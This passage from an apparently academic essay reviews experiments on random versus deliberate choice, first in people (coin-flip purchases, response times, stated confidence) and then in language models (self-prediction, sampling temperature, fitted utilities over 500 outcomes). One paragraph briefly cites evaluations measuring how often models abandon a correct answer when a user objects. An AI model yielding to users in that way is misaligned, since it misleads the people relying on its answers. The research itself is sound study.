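| On any question | 90% | 71% |
| On a given hard question | 39–51% | 33–48% |
| On any easy question | 3% | 6% |
| On any question with a dominated option | 6% | 0% |

Of the 80 students, 61% switched in both parts, 23% switched only when the repetitions were spaced, and 6% never switched. The rest fitted none of the models tested. 29% of students chose the coin flip at least once, again mostly on hard questions.

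Agranov and Ortoleva infer that most of the switching was deliberate. They assume that a person's tastes stay fixed for the few seconds between consecutive repetitions, and that someone who has just compared two gambles doesn't compare them again. Under these assumptions, fluctuating tastes and errors of judgement can explain the 23% but not the 61%.

The response times support the second assumption. In the announced part, students took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition. They were about as fast on repetitions of the question with a dominated option, so the 2 seconds were probably the time needed to move the mouse. In a questionnaire, 52 students who had switched during the announced repetitions gave reasons that two coders classified the same way. Of these students, 79% said they had switched on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify,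 another 12% said they had changed their minds, and none reported a mistake.

Shorter experiments found the same switching in other settings. Half of 26 students switched when the stakes were ten times as high, and 34% of 47 students did when choosing between payment dates. In the experiment closest to a moral question, each of 57 students chose between $13 each for themselves and two others, or $17 for themselves and $27 and $1 for the others. When asked three times in a row, 42% changed their answer at least once.

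Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model could also explain the switching, if a new shock arrives with every answer even when the question is the same. Such shocks could not explain paying for the coin, because an agent that maximises expected utility at the moment of choice would always rather have its preferred gamble than pay for a coin flip. Some purchases may have been mistakes, since 8% of students bought the coin on an easy question and 4% on one with a dominated option. But 24% bought it on a hard question, and others may have wanted to randomise but avoided the fee by doing it in their heads.

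### How caution can make a mixture better

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, develop a general theory of agents that choose the best available mixture. In one version, cautious stochastic choice, the agent has several utility functions. For each one, it works out the sure amount of money that would be as good as the gamble, and then it values the gamble at the lowest of these amounts:

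V(p) = min v⁻¹(E_p[v]),

where the minimum is over the agent's utility functions v, and E_p[v] is the expected utility of gamble p according to v.

Suppose an agent has two utility functions. The first gives full weight to each dollar up to $10 and a fifth of that weight to each further dollar. The second is the same, except that the cutoff is $20. Gamble 1 pays $20 with 95% probability and nothing otherwise. Gamble 2 pays $10 or $30 with equal probability.

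| Option | Worth on the first utility | Worth on the second utility | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $17.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| Gamble 2 | $20.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Fair coin between them | $18.50 | $17.50 | $17.50 |
| Gamble 1 two times in three | $18.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |

Each gamble does badly on one of the utility functions. A random mixture of the two does fairly well on both, so the agent prefers it and would pay a small fee for a coin flip between them. If the agent is asked the question three times and one answer will be picked at random to count, it can get the best mixture without paying by choosing Gamble 1 twice and Gamble 2 once.

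Like an unsure agent, this one doesn't rely on a single measure of value. But an agent that gave each utility function a probability of one half and maximised the average would take Gamble 1 every time. Mixing therefore indicates caution as well as inner conflict, and an agent that never mixes may still be very unsure.

Mixing also doesn't show whether the agent thinks that one of its utility functions is the correct one. If the agent does think so, it should be willing to pay about $1 to find out which, because it could then choose a gamble worth at least $19. If both utility functions are permanent parts of what it wants, like the ambivalence that Makins describes, it has nothing to find out.

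The theory predicts a behaviour that distinguishes deliberate mixing from both noise and fluctuating tastes. Suppose we add a third option, $17.50 for certain. The agent still prefers its $18 mixture, so it takes Gamble 1 two thirds of the time. If we remove Gamble 2, the mixture is no longer possible and the agent always takes the $17.50. Removing Gamble 2 has reduced Gamble 1's share from 67% to zero, which can't happen in a random utility model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent that mixes deliberately must show such a drop for some set of options, unless it randomises only between options it finds equally good.

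Cautious people also find guaranteed amounts attractive, because a guaranteed $17.50 is worth $17.50 on every utility function. They should therefore be prone to the Allais paradoxes, well-known violations of expected utility that often involve a preference for certainty. Agranov and Ortoleva found more of these violations among students who switched during announced repetitions, but the correlation was only 0.22.

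### Close calls

An older explanation of switching is that people make more errors when two options are nearly equal in value, as the probit and logit formulas imply. Economists call this a strength-of-preference effect. Agranov and Ortoleva argued that this effect could not explain their results, because differences in expected utility predicted little once they separated the hard questions from the easy ones.

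Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, point out that the easy and hard questions differed in the size of the utility gap. The average payouts of the two gambles were at least 15 tokens apart in every easy question and at most 7.25 apart in every hard one, so the easy or hard label already captured most of the gap's effect.

Their first experiment covered the middle of the range. At the University of Zurich, 103 students chose between 37 pairs of gambles, four times each, with the repetitions spaced out and unannounced. The researchers used another 20 pairs to estimate each student's utility function. Students switched more often when the two gambles were closer in estimated utility, as the older explanation predicts.

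The students then saw each of the 37 pairs again and could choose a mixture by picking an urn that gave the first gamble a probability of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. In 25% of cases, they chose a true mixture, meaning a probability other than 0 or 100%. If they had switched between the gambles earlier to get this mixture, the share of times they chose the first gamble then should agree with the probability they picked now. The two agreed in only 15% of the 945 cases in which someone mixed.

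A student who wanted a 50% mixture and flipped a mental coin each time would choose each gamble exactly twice only 37.5% of the time, so we can't expect the four answers to match the chosen mixture perfectly. For the mixtures that the students chose, independent randomising would produce a match in about 41% of cases and four identical answers in about 25%. The students actually gave four identical answers in 61% of cases. Most of the time, students who mixed when they had an urn had not been mixing before.

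Two online experiments studied the coin flip. In one, 225 people could flip a coin for free, and did so in 4.7% of choices. Halving all the prizes, which brings the gambles closer together in value, raised this to 5.5%. In the other, 221 people chose the coin 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. A quarter of them paid for a coin at least once, similar to the 29% in Los Angeles.

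Like other models with only response noise, the strength-of-preference account has trouble with dominated options. Only 4 of the 103 students in Zurich ever switched between a gamble that always pays 103 tokens and one that always pays 98. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that this counts against models that add noise directly to utilities. Models that vary a person's risk aversion and cautious stochastic choice both avoid the problem.

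They also accept the announced repetitions in Los Angeles as convincing evidence that some people like to randomise when the opportunity is obvious, though they suggest that announcing the repetitions may have encouraged people to vary their answers. None of their own experiments used announced repetitions in a row, so the two sets of results are compatible. Close calls explain most switching when questions recur unexpectedly, and some people also hedge when they know a question will return.

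Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the Los Angeles design with new gambles and 109 students in Rome. When the repetitions were spaced, 34% of decisions on easy questions and 38% on hard ones differed from the student's first answer. When the repetitions came in a row, 20% and 27% did. These are shares of decisions, so they can't be compared with the 90% and 71% of students who switched at least once in Los Angeles. Students who had switched on a question when its repetitions were spaced were more likely than those who hadn't to switch on it when it was repeated in a row (34% against 19%).

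Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop between the two conditions to inattention and most of what remains to strategy, which again assumes that noise disappears when a question is repeated immediately. Their more distinctive finding is that students switched more when each gamble was better in some way, for example when the one with the better chance of the top prize also had the greater chance of paying nothing. They suggest that students occasionally tried for the top prize when neither gamble was clearly better.

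Conflict between attributes and closeness in value may both contribute to the switching. The paper concludes that closeness in average payout doesn't explain it, and the first analysis supports this. But once the analysis includes a measure of conflict, a larger difference in average payout clearly goes with less switching.

### Choosing again from one's own mixture

Someone who builds a mixture because it is the best one available should still want it when they see it again. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) used this idea in an online experiment with 900 people, 676 of whom remained after checks. In the first part, participants saw 12 pairs of gambles and could set any mixture of each pair in steps of 10%, or opt out and let the computer choose. In the second part, they chose between one of the original gambles and the mixture they had built, and could again mix the two.

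Suppose someone builds a mixture with 70% of gamble A and 30% of gamble B. If they chose it because they like that mixture best, they should put all the weight on the mixture in the second part. If the 70% instead reflects a noisy preference for A over B, then A is better than the mixture, and they should put more than half the weight on A.

Adeney ran three versions. In the first, people set mixtures with a slider. In the second, they answered each question ten times, and the share of each answer became the mixture. In the third, they used the slider again but were told before the second part that their earlier mixtures would return. About half of the mixtures set with the slider, and two thirds of those from repeated answers, put all the weight on one gamble. The results below cover the remaining mixtures, and some mixtures fit both explanations.

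| Version | Fits a taste for mixtures | Fits noisy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 75.7% |
| Ten repeated choices | 11.4% | 78.4% |
| Slider, with notice | 23.7% | 75.7% |
| Expected from random answers | 18.2% | 60–69% |

Adeney concludes that noise is the main cause of mixing. In the first two versions, fewer answers fit a taste for mixtures than chance would produce. With notice, more answers fit than chance would produce, so some people may not have recognised their own mixtures.

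The 76–78% figure overstates the support for the noise explanation. About 30% of these answers split the weight equally in the first part. In those cases the noise explanation makes no prediction about the second part, so any answer there counts as fitting it. Without these cases, noise fits about 65% of the answers in the first slider version, compared with the 55% expected from random answers, so the support is real but much weaker.

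The test is also stricter on agents that prefer mixtures, because it requires them to put at least 90% of the weight on their earlier mixture. Consider the cautious agent from the example, which wants Gamble 1 two times in three. If it builds an equal mixture by mistake and is then offered that mixture beside Gamble 1, it will put about 30% of the weight on Gamble 1 to correct the error. The test would count this answer as noise, even though the agent strictly prefers mixing and made only one small mistake.

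### Opting out as a sign of doubt

Adeney measures preference uncertainty by whether people opt out of a question. He reports that they left roughly 10–15% of first-part questions unanswered. If they opted out because they could not compare the two gambles, they should also have been unable to compare one of those gambles with a mixture of the two. But people who opted out in the first slider version answered the related question 76% of the time, so he finds little evidence that uncertainty causes mixing.

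Opting out is a poor measure of value uncertainty. An unsure agent that maximises expected value has no reason to opt out unless its estimates of the options' values are exactly tied. Opting out could instead reveal a preferential gap, where the agent prefers neither option but is not exactly indifferent between them.

Even as a measure of gaps, it probably misses many. Adeney calls it a likely lower bound, because people tend to prefer answering to skipping, and those who dislike unknown odds would avoid the computer's undisclosed mixture. Anyone with a gap could also set the slider somewhere in the middle. The checks also removed people who opted out of every question in either part, and these people may have been among the most uncertain.

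*Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that charged students for choosing instead of for a coin flip. The 175 students, in China, were offered a bet or an alternative, such as a sure payment. They could pay ¥0.10 to pick one, or let the computer pick at random for free. The fee removes the incentive to flip a mental coin, because students who want to randomise can do so for free through the computer. The share of students who let the computer pick at least once was 78%, far more than the 25–29% who paid for a coin flip in the other experiments.

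Shi and colleagues varied the sure payment to measure the range of payments over which each student declined to choose. An expected-value maximiser would let the computer decide only when the two options were within ¥0.20 of each other, since a random pick then costs less than the fee. Its range would be at most ¥0.40 wide, even if it was very unsure what the bet was worth. The students' average range was ¥1.35 for a 70% chance of ¥24, and ¥4.74 for a 25% chance of ¥80. Students with wider ranges also tended to report less than full confidence over a wider range of payments.

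These ranges are hard to explain by the kind of caution described above. A cautious agent never strictly prefers a mixture of a gamble and a sure payment, because the payment has the same value on all its utility functions. A gap in preferences explains them better, and so does a reluctance to pay for small improvements. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that the procedure kept offering each student payments close to the point of indifference, where they expect people to randomise most.

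The ranges also did not predict switching. Students chose directly between the two bets nine times, with other questions in between. If a student's ranges for the two bets did not overlap, one bet was clearly better for that student, who should have chosen it every time. But about half of the students switched, both among those whose ranges did not overlap (60 of 119) and among those whose ranges did (28 of 56). Declining to choose in one task and switching in the other apparently had different causes.

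### Repeating a question to a language model

Switching answers when the repetitions are announced is evidence of deliberate mixing only if the cause of the noise stays the same between answers. A language model breaks this assumption at any temperature above zero, because it samples each answer afresh. If it gives A a probability of 76% every time, it will switch within three separate conversations 55% of the time, even if it has no preference for mixing. At a temperature of zero, it should repeat its answer even if it would pay for a coin flip.

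Asking all three questions in one conversation creates a different problem, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. The model might repeat its first answer to be consistent, which would hide its noise. Or it might take the repeated question as a hint that its first answer was wrong and change it, which would look like hedging. An experimenter could check for both by writing the earlier answers into the conversation and seeing whether the model repeats them or switches.

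People in these experiments also had a reason to hedge, because one of their answers would count and they didn't know which. A model has that reason only if it believes it is in the same situation. The experimenter could tell it in some conversations that one of its three answers, chosen at random, will take effect, and in others that only the first will. Deliberate mixing across the three answers should disappear in the second case, while sampling noise should stay the same.

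The pattern of answers would also help. An agent that wants to choose A two-thirds of the time and remembers its earlier answers can choose A twice and B once in every set of three. Independent draws with the same probabilities would produce that split only 44% of the time.

Tests that offer a mixture as a separate option depend less on memory. The experimenter can describe a coin flip in the prompt, or show the model a mixture that the model built in an earlier conversation. A noisy model will sometimes pick the coin flip by accident, so the experimenter needs a comparison, such as a coin flip between a good option and one that the good option dominates. Caution gives an agent no reason to choose this second coin flip, so if the model picks it as often as the first, the likely cause is noise.

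## Response times and reported confidence

An observer can record which option an agent picks, how long it takes to choose, and how confident it later says it was. Economists have used both response times and reported confidence to study the values behind noisy choices.

### Quick choices and slow ones

An agent can choose A 76% of the time even if A is worth less than B on average. Suppose A is better by about 0.5 on 76% of occasions, and B is better by about 3 on the others. A is then worth 0.34 less than B on average. The probit and logit formulas rule this out by assuming symmetric noise, but choices alone can't confirm that assumption.

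Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use response times instead of that assumption. People usually decide faster when the options are further apart in value, so the model lets response time be any decreasing function of the gap on that occasion. The agent in the example would choose B quickly, because it does so only when the gap is large. By their theorem, A is worth at least as much as B on average if

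F_B(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × F_A(t) for every time t,

where p is the share of choices that go to A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the fractions of A choices and B choices that the agent makes within time t. In other words, if we count only the choices that take no longer than t, A must be at least as common as B, wherever we set t.

Here are two possible records of 100 choices:

| Time taken | First record | Second record |
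|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 second | 15 A, 3 B | 2 A, 14 B |
| Up to 2 seconds | 45 A, 10 B | 30 A, 20 B |
| Any length | 76 A, 24 B | 76 A, 24 B |

If A also leads at every cutoff in between, the first record shows that A is worth more on average. The second record doesn't show which option is worth more on average, because its quick B choices could come from value gaps large enough to outweigh all the A choices, or from gaps only slightly larger than the rest.

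The theorem works because the average gap can be written as

average gap = ∫ [P(gap > v) − P(gap < −v)] dv,

where the integral runs over all positive v. The choices that take less than a given time are those with a gap larger than some v, so counting them compares the two probabilities at that v. If A always leads, the bracket is never negative, and neither is the average.

The condition can fail for both options. In one of the paper's examples, an agent whose attitude to risk varies chooses between $1 for sure and a 5% chance of $20. It takes the sure dollar 60% of the time, but the gamble's average utility is higher by 0.05. The largest utility gaps all favour the gamble, so the quickest choices should be gambles, even though the agent chooses the sure dollar more often. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer that the agent prefers the sure dollar, whereas the theorem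 supports no conclusion.

If the noise is symmetric, response times help with the scale problem. Suppose an agent picks A over B 76% of the time and A over D 92% of the time. D might be worse than B, or the noise might be smaller in the second comparison. With symmetric noise, the gap between A and B exceeds twice its average as often as it falls below zero, which is 24% of the time. If larger gaps produce quicker choices, the quickest 24 of every 76 choices of A over B are those where the gap is more than twice its average. For A and D, the same reasoning picks out the quickest 8 of every 92. If the slowest choice in the first group takes 3 seconds and the slowest in the second takes 4, A's average lead over B is larger than its average lead over D. This assumes that a gap of a given size takes equally long to notice in both comparisons.

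None of this shows whether the agent is unsure. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention errors of perception, changing tastes and differences between people as possible sources of randomness, and their theorem applies to all of them. In the restaurant example, the gap that decides the choice has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41 for each of the three agents. If they all decide faster when the gap is larger, their response times will match too. On the quickest 26% of evenings, each agent goes out 93% of the time, and on the rest it goes out 70% of the time.

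Response times could still identify one kind of noisy agent, whose errors are last-moment slips made after it has compared the options. Its speed depends on the true gap of 1 and is unrelated to the slip, so its mistakes take as long as its correct choices. People's response times don't fit that pattern, so last-moment slips can't fully explain the noise in their choices.

### How much evidence is enough

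The drift-diffusion model describes what might happen during the pause before a choice. Evidence about the two options arrives as a running total,

Z(t) = δt + α√2 B(t),

where δ is the true difference in value, B(t) is a continuous random walk and α measures how noisy the evidence is. The agent chooses the first option when the total reaches a boundary b and the second when it reaches −b.

In the standard version, the boundary stays constant. This is the best policy for an agent that knows how far apart the options are but not which is better, and is penalized at a constant rate for the time it takes. If the total is still near zero after a long wait, the agent can only conclude that the evidence so far has been unhelpful, so it continues as if it had just started.

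Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, consider an agent that also doesn't know how far apart the options are and starts with a normal prior over the value of each. A total near zero after a long wait now suggests that the options are almost equally good, so more thought is unlikely to be worth the time. The agent therefore accepts weaker evidence as time passes, and the boundary eventually falls to zero.

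An earlier version of the paper, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), gives an approximate formula for how large the estimated difference must be before the agent stops:

k(t) ≈ 1/(2cα²(1/σ₀² + t/α²)²),

where c is the cost of time and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the agent's initial beliefs. With c = 0.05 and the other two parameters equal to 1, the agent stops at time 4 if the estimated difference is at least 0.4, and at time 9 if it is at least 0.1.

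The two versions make different predictions about accuracy. For an agent that stops at time t, the odds of a correct choice are e^(δb(t)/α²) to 1. With a constant boundary that keeps the exponent at 1.15, the agent is right 76% of the time, however long it takes. Its accuracy drops to 64% if the boundary has fallen by half. Many experiments find that people's slower decisions are less accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues report that their approximate boundary describes more of the subjects in their data than a constant one. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) finds evidence in chess players' move times that is consistent with unknown value differences.

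A drop in accuracy is still weak evidence that an agent is unsure how far apart the options are. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that almost any boundary is optimal if the cost of time can vary, so an agent that knows the difference but grows impatient could show the same drop. Mixing easy and hard choices also produces a drop, even with a constant boundary, because the hard choices are slower and less accurate. Repeating a single choice avoids this problem, but the optimal boundary for one choice need not fall steadily on its way to zero.

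Both versions also describe an agent that doesn't know which option is better. The noisy agent in the restaurant example knows that A is worth 1 more than B, so it has no reason to gather evidence. How long an agent chooses to think may therefore be more informative than how its accuracy changes. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to take longer to choose between two apartments than between two lunches with the same difference in value, because people start out less sure what an apartment is worth to them. An experimenter could look for the same pattern in other agents, provided that delay is equally bad for the agent in both tasks.

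### Asking people how sure they are

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured uncertainty more directly, by asking people about it. In their main experiment on risk, 500 people recruited online stated the sure payment they valued as much as a lottery. Each lottery paid between $15 and $25 with a probability from 1% to 99%, and nothing otherwise. Participants then saw their stated amount again and reported, as a percentage, how certain they were that they actually valued the lottery within 50 cents of it. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus that percentage, and it was above zero for 83% of the stated amounts.

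People who reported more of it responded less to the odds. When the chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points, the price rose by about 7.3% of the prize for someone who reported no uncertainty, but by only about 4% for someone who reported 50%. For a $20 prize, the estimates imply these average prices:

| Chance of winning $20 | No reported uncertainty | 50% reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
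| 10% | $5.40 | $7.20 |
| 90% | $17.10 | $13.60 |

Uncertain people appear to like risk when the chance is small and dislike it when the chance is large. Enke and Graeber's explanation is that these people find the problem hard and stay close to a middling answer.

When the same lottery came up twice, people who reported more uncertainty changed their price more, with a rank correlation of 0.27. That correlation is modest, but the difference between two prices is a rough measure of how much someone's prices vary. Reported uncertainty was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two occasions.

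The question could measure either doubt about value or awareness of one's own errors. If we ask the unsure agent how certain it is that a restaurant's true worth is within 0.5 of the price it has just named, it should say 28%, because its remaining doubt has a standard deviation of 1.41. A noisy agent that knows its prices have an error of that size would give the same answer. If we instead ask the unsure agent whether it has named the best price given what it knows, it should be completely certain. Enke and Graeber define cognitive uncertainty in this second way, as doubt about which decision maximises expected utility, but a person who reads "actually value" may well answer the first question.

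Part of the measure clearly reflects difficulty with the calculation. Reported uncertainty rose when the experiment replaced a probability such as 10% with a sum like (7×6/2 − 11)%, which makes the lottery harder to work out without changing its value. Answers to similar questions also predict mistakes in problems with a correct statistical answer, where uncertainty about one's preferences plays no part. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that people may not know their true preferences, and they warn that the measure can't identify the source of the noise. Repeating the question would help here too, because an agent that reports great uncertainty but names the same price every time is more likely to doubt the value than to be making random errors.

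### Errors an agent corrects for

Another clue is whether noise changes an agent's average answer or only scatters its answers. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (Woodford, 2022) distinguishes early noise, in how the mind represents the options, from late noise, in the final comparison. An agent can allow for early noise by moving its estimates towards what it expected beforehand, just as the unsure agent moves halfway from the review's figure to 1. It can't correct for late noise this way, because that noise comes after the estimates.

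In a model by Khaw and colleagues that Woodford presents, people choose between a sure amount and a chance of a larger one, and represent both amounts with some noise. At the noise level that fits a 1951 experiment, someone who only wants to maximise their average winnings would need an even chance of winning about $2.10 to give up a sure dollar. With twice the noise, they would need about $2.45. Late noise would make the choices more random but leave the required prize at $2.

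Khaw and colleagues found that people with noisier choices were more averse to risk, and that multiplying all the amounts by the same factor left choice frequencies unchanged. The model predicts both results. They support early noise, but they concern how people represent amounts of money and don't show that people are unsure what money is worth to them.

### Confidence with money at stake

Enke and Graeber's experiment did not reward people for reporting their confidence accurately. *Measuring decision confidence* (Arts, Ong and Qiu, 2024) tested a measure that affects what people receive. Subjects compared 13 sure payments between €0 and €10 with a lottery that had equal chances of paying €9 or €1. For each pair, they chose one option and reported how confident they were. Separately, they used a slider to set the probability of receiving the lottery instead of the payment.

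The slider settings closely matched the confidence reports, with median correlations between 0.86 and 0.89, even without any mention of confidence in the slider task. In the second experiment, the subjects gave the different types of answer at least a week apart, so they are unlikely to have just copied earlier answers. Some of the agreement is unavoidable, because anyone who likes money will move from the lottery to the sure payment on both measures as the payment rises from €0 to €10.

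The manipulations provide better evidence. When a lottery had four possible prizes instead of two, with the same average prize, people reported less confidence, set probabilities closer to one half, and did so over a wider range of payments. Practice with the lottery had the opposite effect.

The slider can't reveal doubt in an expected-value maximiser, which has no reason to mix. It also can't separate doubt about value from difficulty calculating it, because extra prizes make a lottery harder to assess even for someone who knows exactly what money is worth to them.

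### What language models know about their own choices

With a language model, an experimenter can often measure the noise directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses choices that models answer with a single word or symbol. A model draws its answer from probabilities, which researchers can read if they have access to them. We could therefore ask a model how confident it is in a preference and compare its answer with the probability that it picks the option it says it prefers.

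*Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares two such measures on value questions, such as how important family is. One is the probability the model assigns to each answer letter, and the other is the percentage it states for each answer when asked. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks for the difference in probability between a model's top two choices. In an early training example, the model only tried out plausible figures in its reasoning, such as 0.9 and 0.05, and its answer earned no reward. A number produced this way is weak evidence of the model's own probabilities.

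Most tests of stated confidence use questions with correct answers. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered such questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and either committed to it or withdrew it. The confidence ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median difference was 0.20 for numerical ratings and 0.02 for confidence based on the model's answer probabilities.

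Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. If the same holds for preferences, a confident model should be less likely to change its choice. But an agent can be ready to commit to an option while very unsure what it is worth. For example, the unsure expected-value maximiser is ready to commit whenever its estimate is clearly above zero.

Even an accurate report might not depend on anything private to the model. Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds when they can know things about them that an outside observer with the same evidence could not. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in models by asking them how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They compared the predictions with measured rates in nine evaluations,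 using models from six developers.

| Who or what the prediction is about | What the predictor sees | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each describing itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

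The models did no better when the question was about themselves, so their answers seem to rely on general knowledge of AI systems. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying their own tendencies. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the fine-tuning. These evaluations cover conduct more than preferences, but a model would need to get similar rates right to report its own variability accurately.

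A more specific test uses sampling temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether they had produced a sentence at a high or low temperature. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that such judgments follow the style of the text, so a model asked for a factual sentence will usually report a low temperature.

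However, some evidence suggests that a model can predict its own behaviour using information that another model lacks. In an experiment described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same kind of data. The first model did better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could succeed by working out its answer and then describing it. It also reports that, in the tests it examines, a simple linear predictor given only the input does as well as the model itself.

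Researchers have also trained preferences into a model so that they know what it should report. The model learns to choose for fictional characters from examples that never state how much each character cares about, say, the price or noise of a washing machine. It then has to report those weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares the reported weights with the intended ones and with those that best explain the model's choices. A logistic regression estimates this last set, with every weight multiplied by the model's precision. A model could therefore report the relative weights correctly without knowing how noisily it applies them.

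Longer self-descriptions have the same weakness as single ratings. *The Quine Test* (2026) gave one model's description of itself to a second model and checked whether the second made the same choices on 110 questions about preferences. On average it did not, in tests of ten models with descriptions of up to 2,000 words. Descriptions did work when researchers had first given the describing model an explicit policy to follow, so language models can convey preferences in words when they have a written rule to describe.

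A version of the slider could avoid relying on self-descriptions, but the experimenter should make the random draw. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that when language models are asked to choose an option with a given probability, their first answer switches abruptly from one option to the other as that probability rises. A model that sets a 40% chance of A might therefore never pick A if it has to make the draw itself.

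### Why response time doesn't carry over

An animal that sees the same picture twice processes it slightly differently each time, which can change both its answer and its speed. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a deterministic model given the same input repeats the same computation and produces the same answer probabilities. If the model then draws a one-word answer at random, the draw comes after all the computation that could have revealed a close call. The draw resembles a last-moment slip, and the response time doesn't depend on which answer is drawn. Any delay a user notices may just reflect how busy the computers are.

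The length of a model's reasoning before it answers could substitute for response time, since it varies from answer to answer. But it also depends on training, on limits set by the developer or user, and on how much there is to say about the topic. Before applying the theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues to reasoning length, an experimenter would have to show that the reasoning gets shorter as the gap in value between the options grows, for example by adding larger and larger bonuses to one option. The same relationship would have to hold whichever option the model values more. Otherwise, a model trained to justify refusals at length would appear nearly indifferent whenever it refused.

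## Forced choices put to language models

A language model's response time reveals little, but a model will answer far more questions than any person would. This has let researchers estimate how much models value hundreds of outcomes, mostly by asking them to choose between two options. The estimates usually come from Thurstone's model, so they don't show why the answers vary.

### A value and a variance for 500 outcomes

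Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, 18 with open weights and 5 proprietary, and asked which the model would prefer. The model could reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order at a temperature of 1, and averaged the answers.

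They then used Thurstone's formula, with uncorrelated draws, to fit a mean and a variance for each outcome.

Larger models were more decisive, meaning their choice shares were further from 50%. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cycles, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models. All of these models came out by the end of 2024.

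The drop in cycles partly repeats the finding about decisiveness, since a model can have fewer cycles because its values are more coherent or because its answers are less random. For example, a noisy agent with fixed values of 2, 1 and 0 for three outcomes might pick the better of two neighbouring outcomes 76% of the time and the best over the worst 92% of the time. About 10% of its sampled triples would then be cycles, even though its values are consistent.

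### Comparing variances across outcomes

An observer who sees choices between only two outcomes can infer only the ratio of the value gap to the spread. With more outcomes, the observer can also tell which have larger spreads. Suppose three benchmark outcomes have means of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Outcomes X and Y both have a mean of 1, but X has a standard deviation of 1 and Y a standard deviation of 3.

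| Benchmark's mean | Share choosing X over it | Share choosing Y over it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 38% |

Y's larger spread keeps its shares closer to 50%. Doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave the table unchanged, so the choices identify only relative variances. With n outcomes, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and, once the analyst has fixed a zero point and a unit, 2n − 2 unknowns. The pairs outnumber the unknowns when there are five or more outcomes. This relies on the model's assumption that the draws are normal and independent.

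The middle row shows that choices between outcomes with equal means give no information about the variances. Mazeika and colleagues concentrated their questions on pairs with similar estimated means, which is efficient for ranking outcomes but poor for measuring their variances.

Even a precise estimate of the variance doesn't show why the model's answers vary. The model may be unsure how good an option is, and different wordings may lead it to weigh different considerations. Sampling each answer at random adds variation, and so does any tendency to favour the first option. The model may also be imitating disagreement among the people whose writing it learned from.

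A small variance doesn't show certainty either. If an agent always chose the option with the highest expected value and read the same prompt in every conversation, the fit would assign it almost no variance, however unsure it was of the outcomes' values.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues treat any inconsistency left over after the fit as random variation. It argues that a language model's preferences change with the context in which it is deployed. If so, some of the apparent noise is a consistent response to context, which the fitted model leaves out.

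### Sampling temperature

One source of randomness in a language model is known exactly. To produce a one-word answer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. The software then draws a word with probability proportional to e^(score/temperature). (Models actually work with tokens, which can be parts of words, but "A" and "B" are single tokens.)

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that this rule is exactly a random utility model,

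Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ,

where uᵢ is the score of word i, τ is the temperature, and the εᵢ are the independent errors from which McFadden derived the logit formula. Adding such errors to the scores and taking the highest total gives each word the same probability as drawing it directly.

Suppose that the answer "restaurant" scores 1.15 higher than "home", and that no other word has a realistic chance. The temperature then determines how often the model picks the restaurant:

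| Temperature | Share choosing the restaurant |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

Economists studying people have to assume a size and distribution for the errors, but with a language model the experimenter sets the size, and anyone with access to the model's internals can read the scores directly. The scale problem still arises at an earlier step, because nobody knows how many points of score a unit of value should produce.

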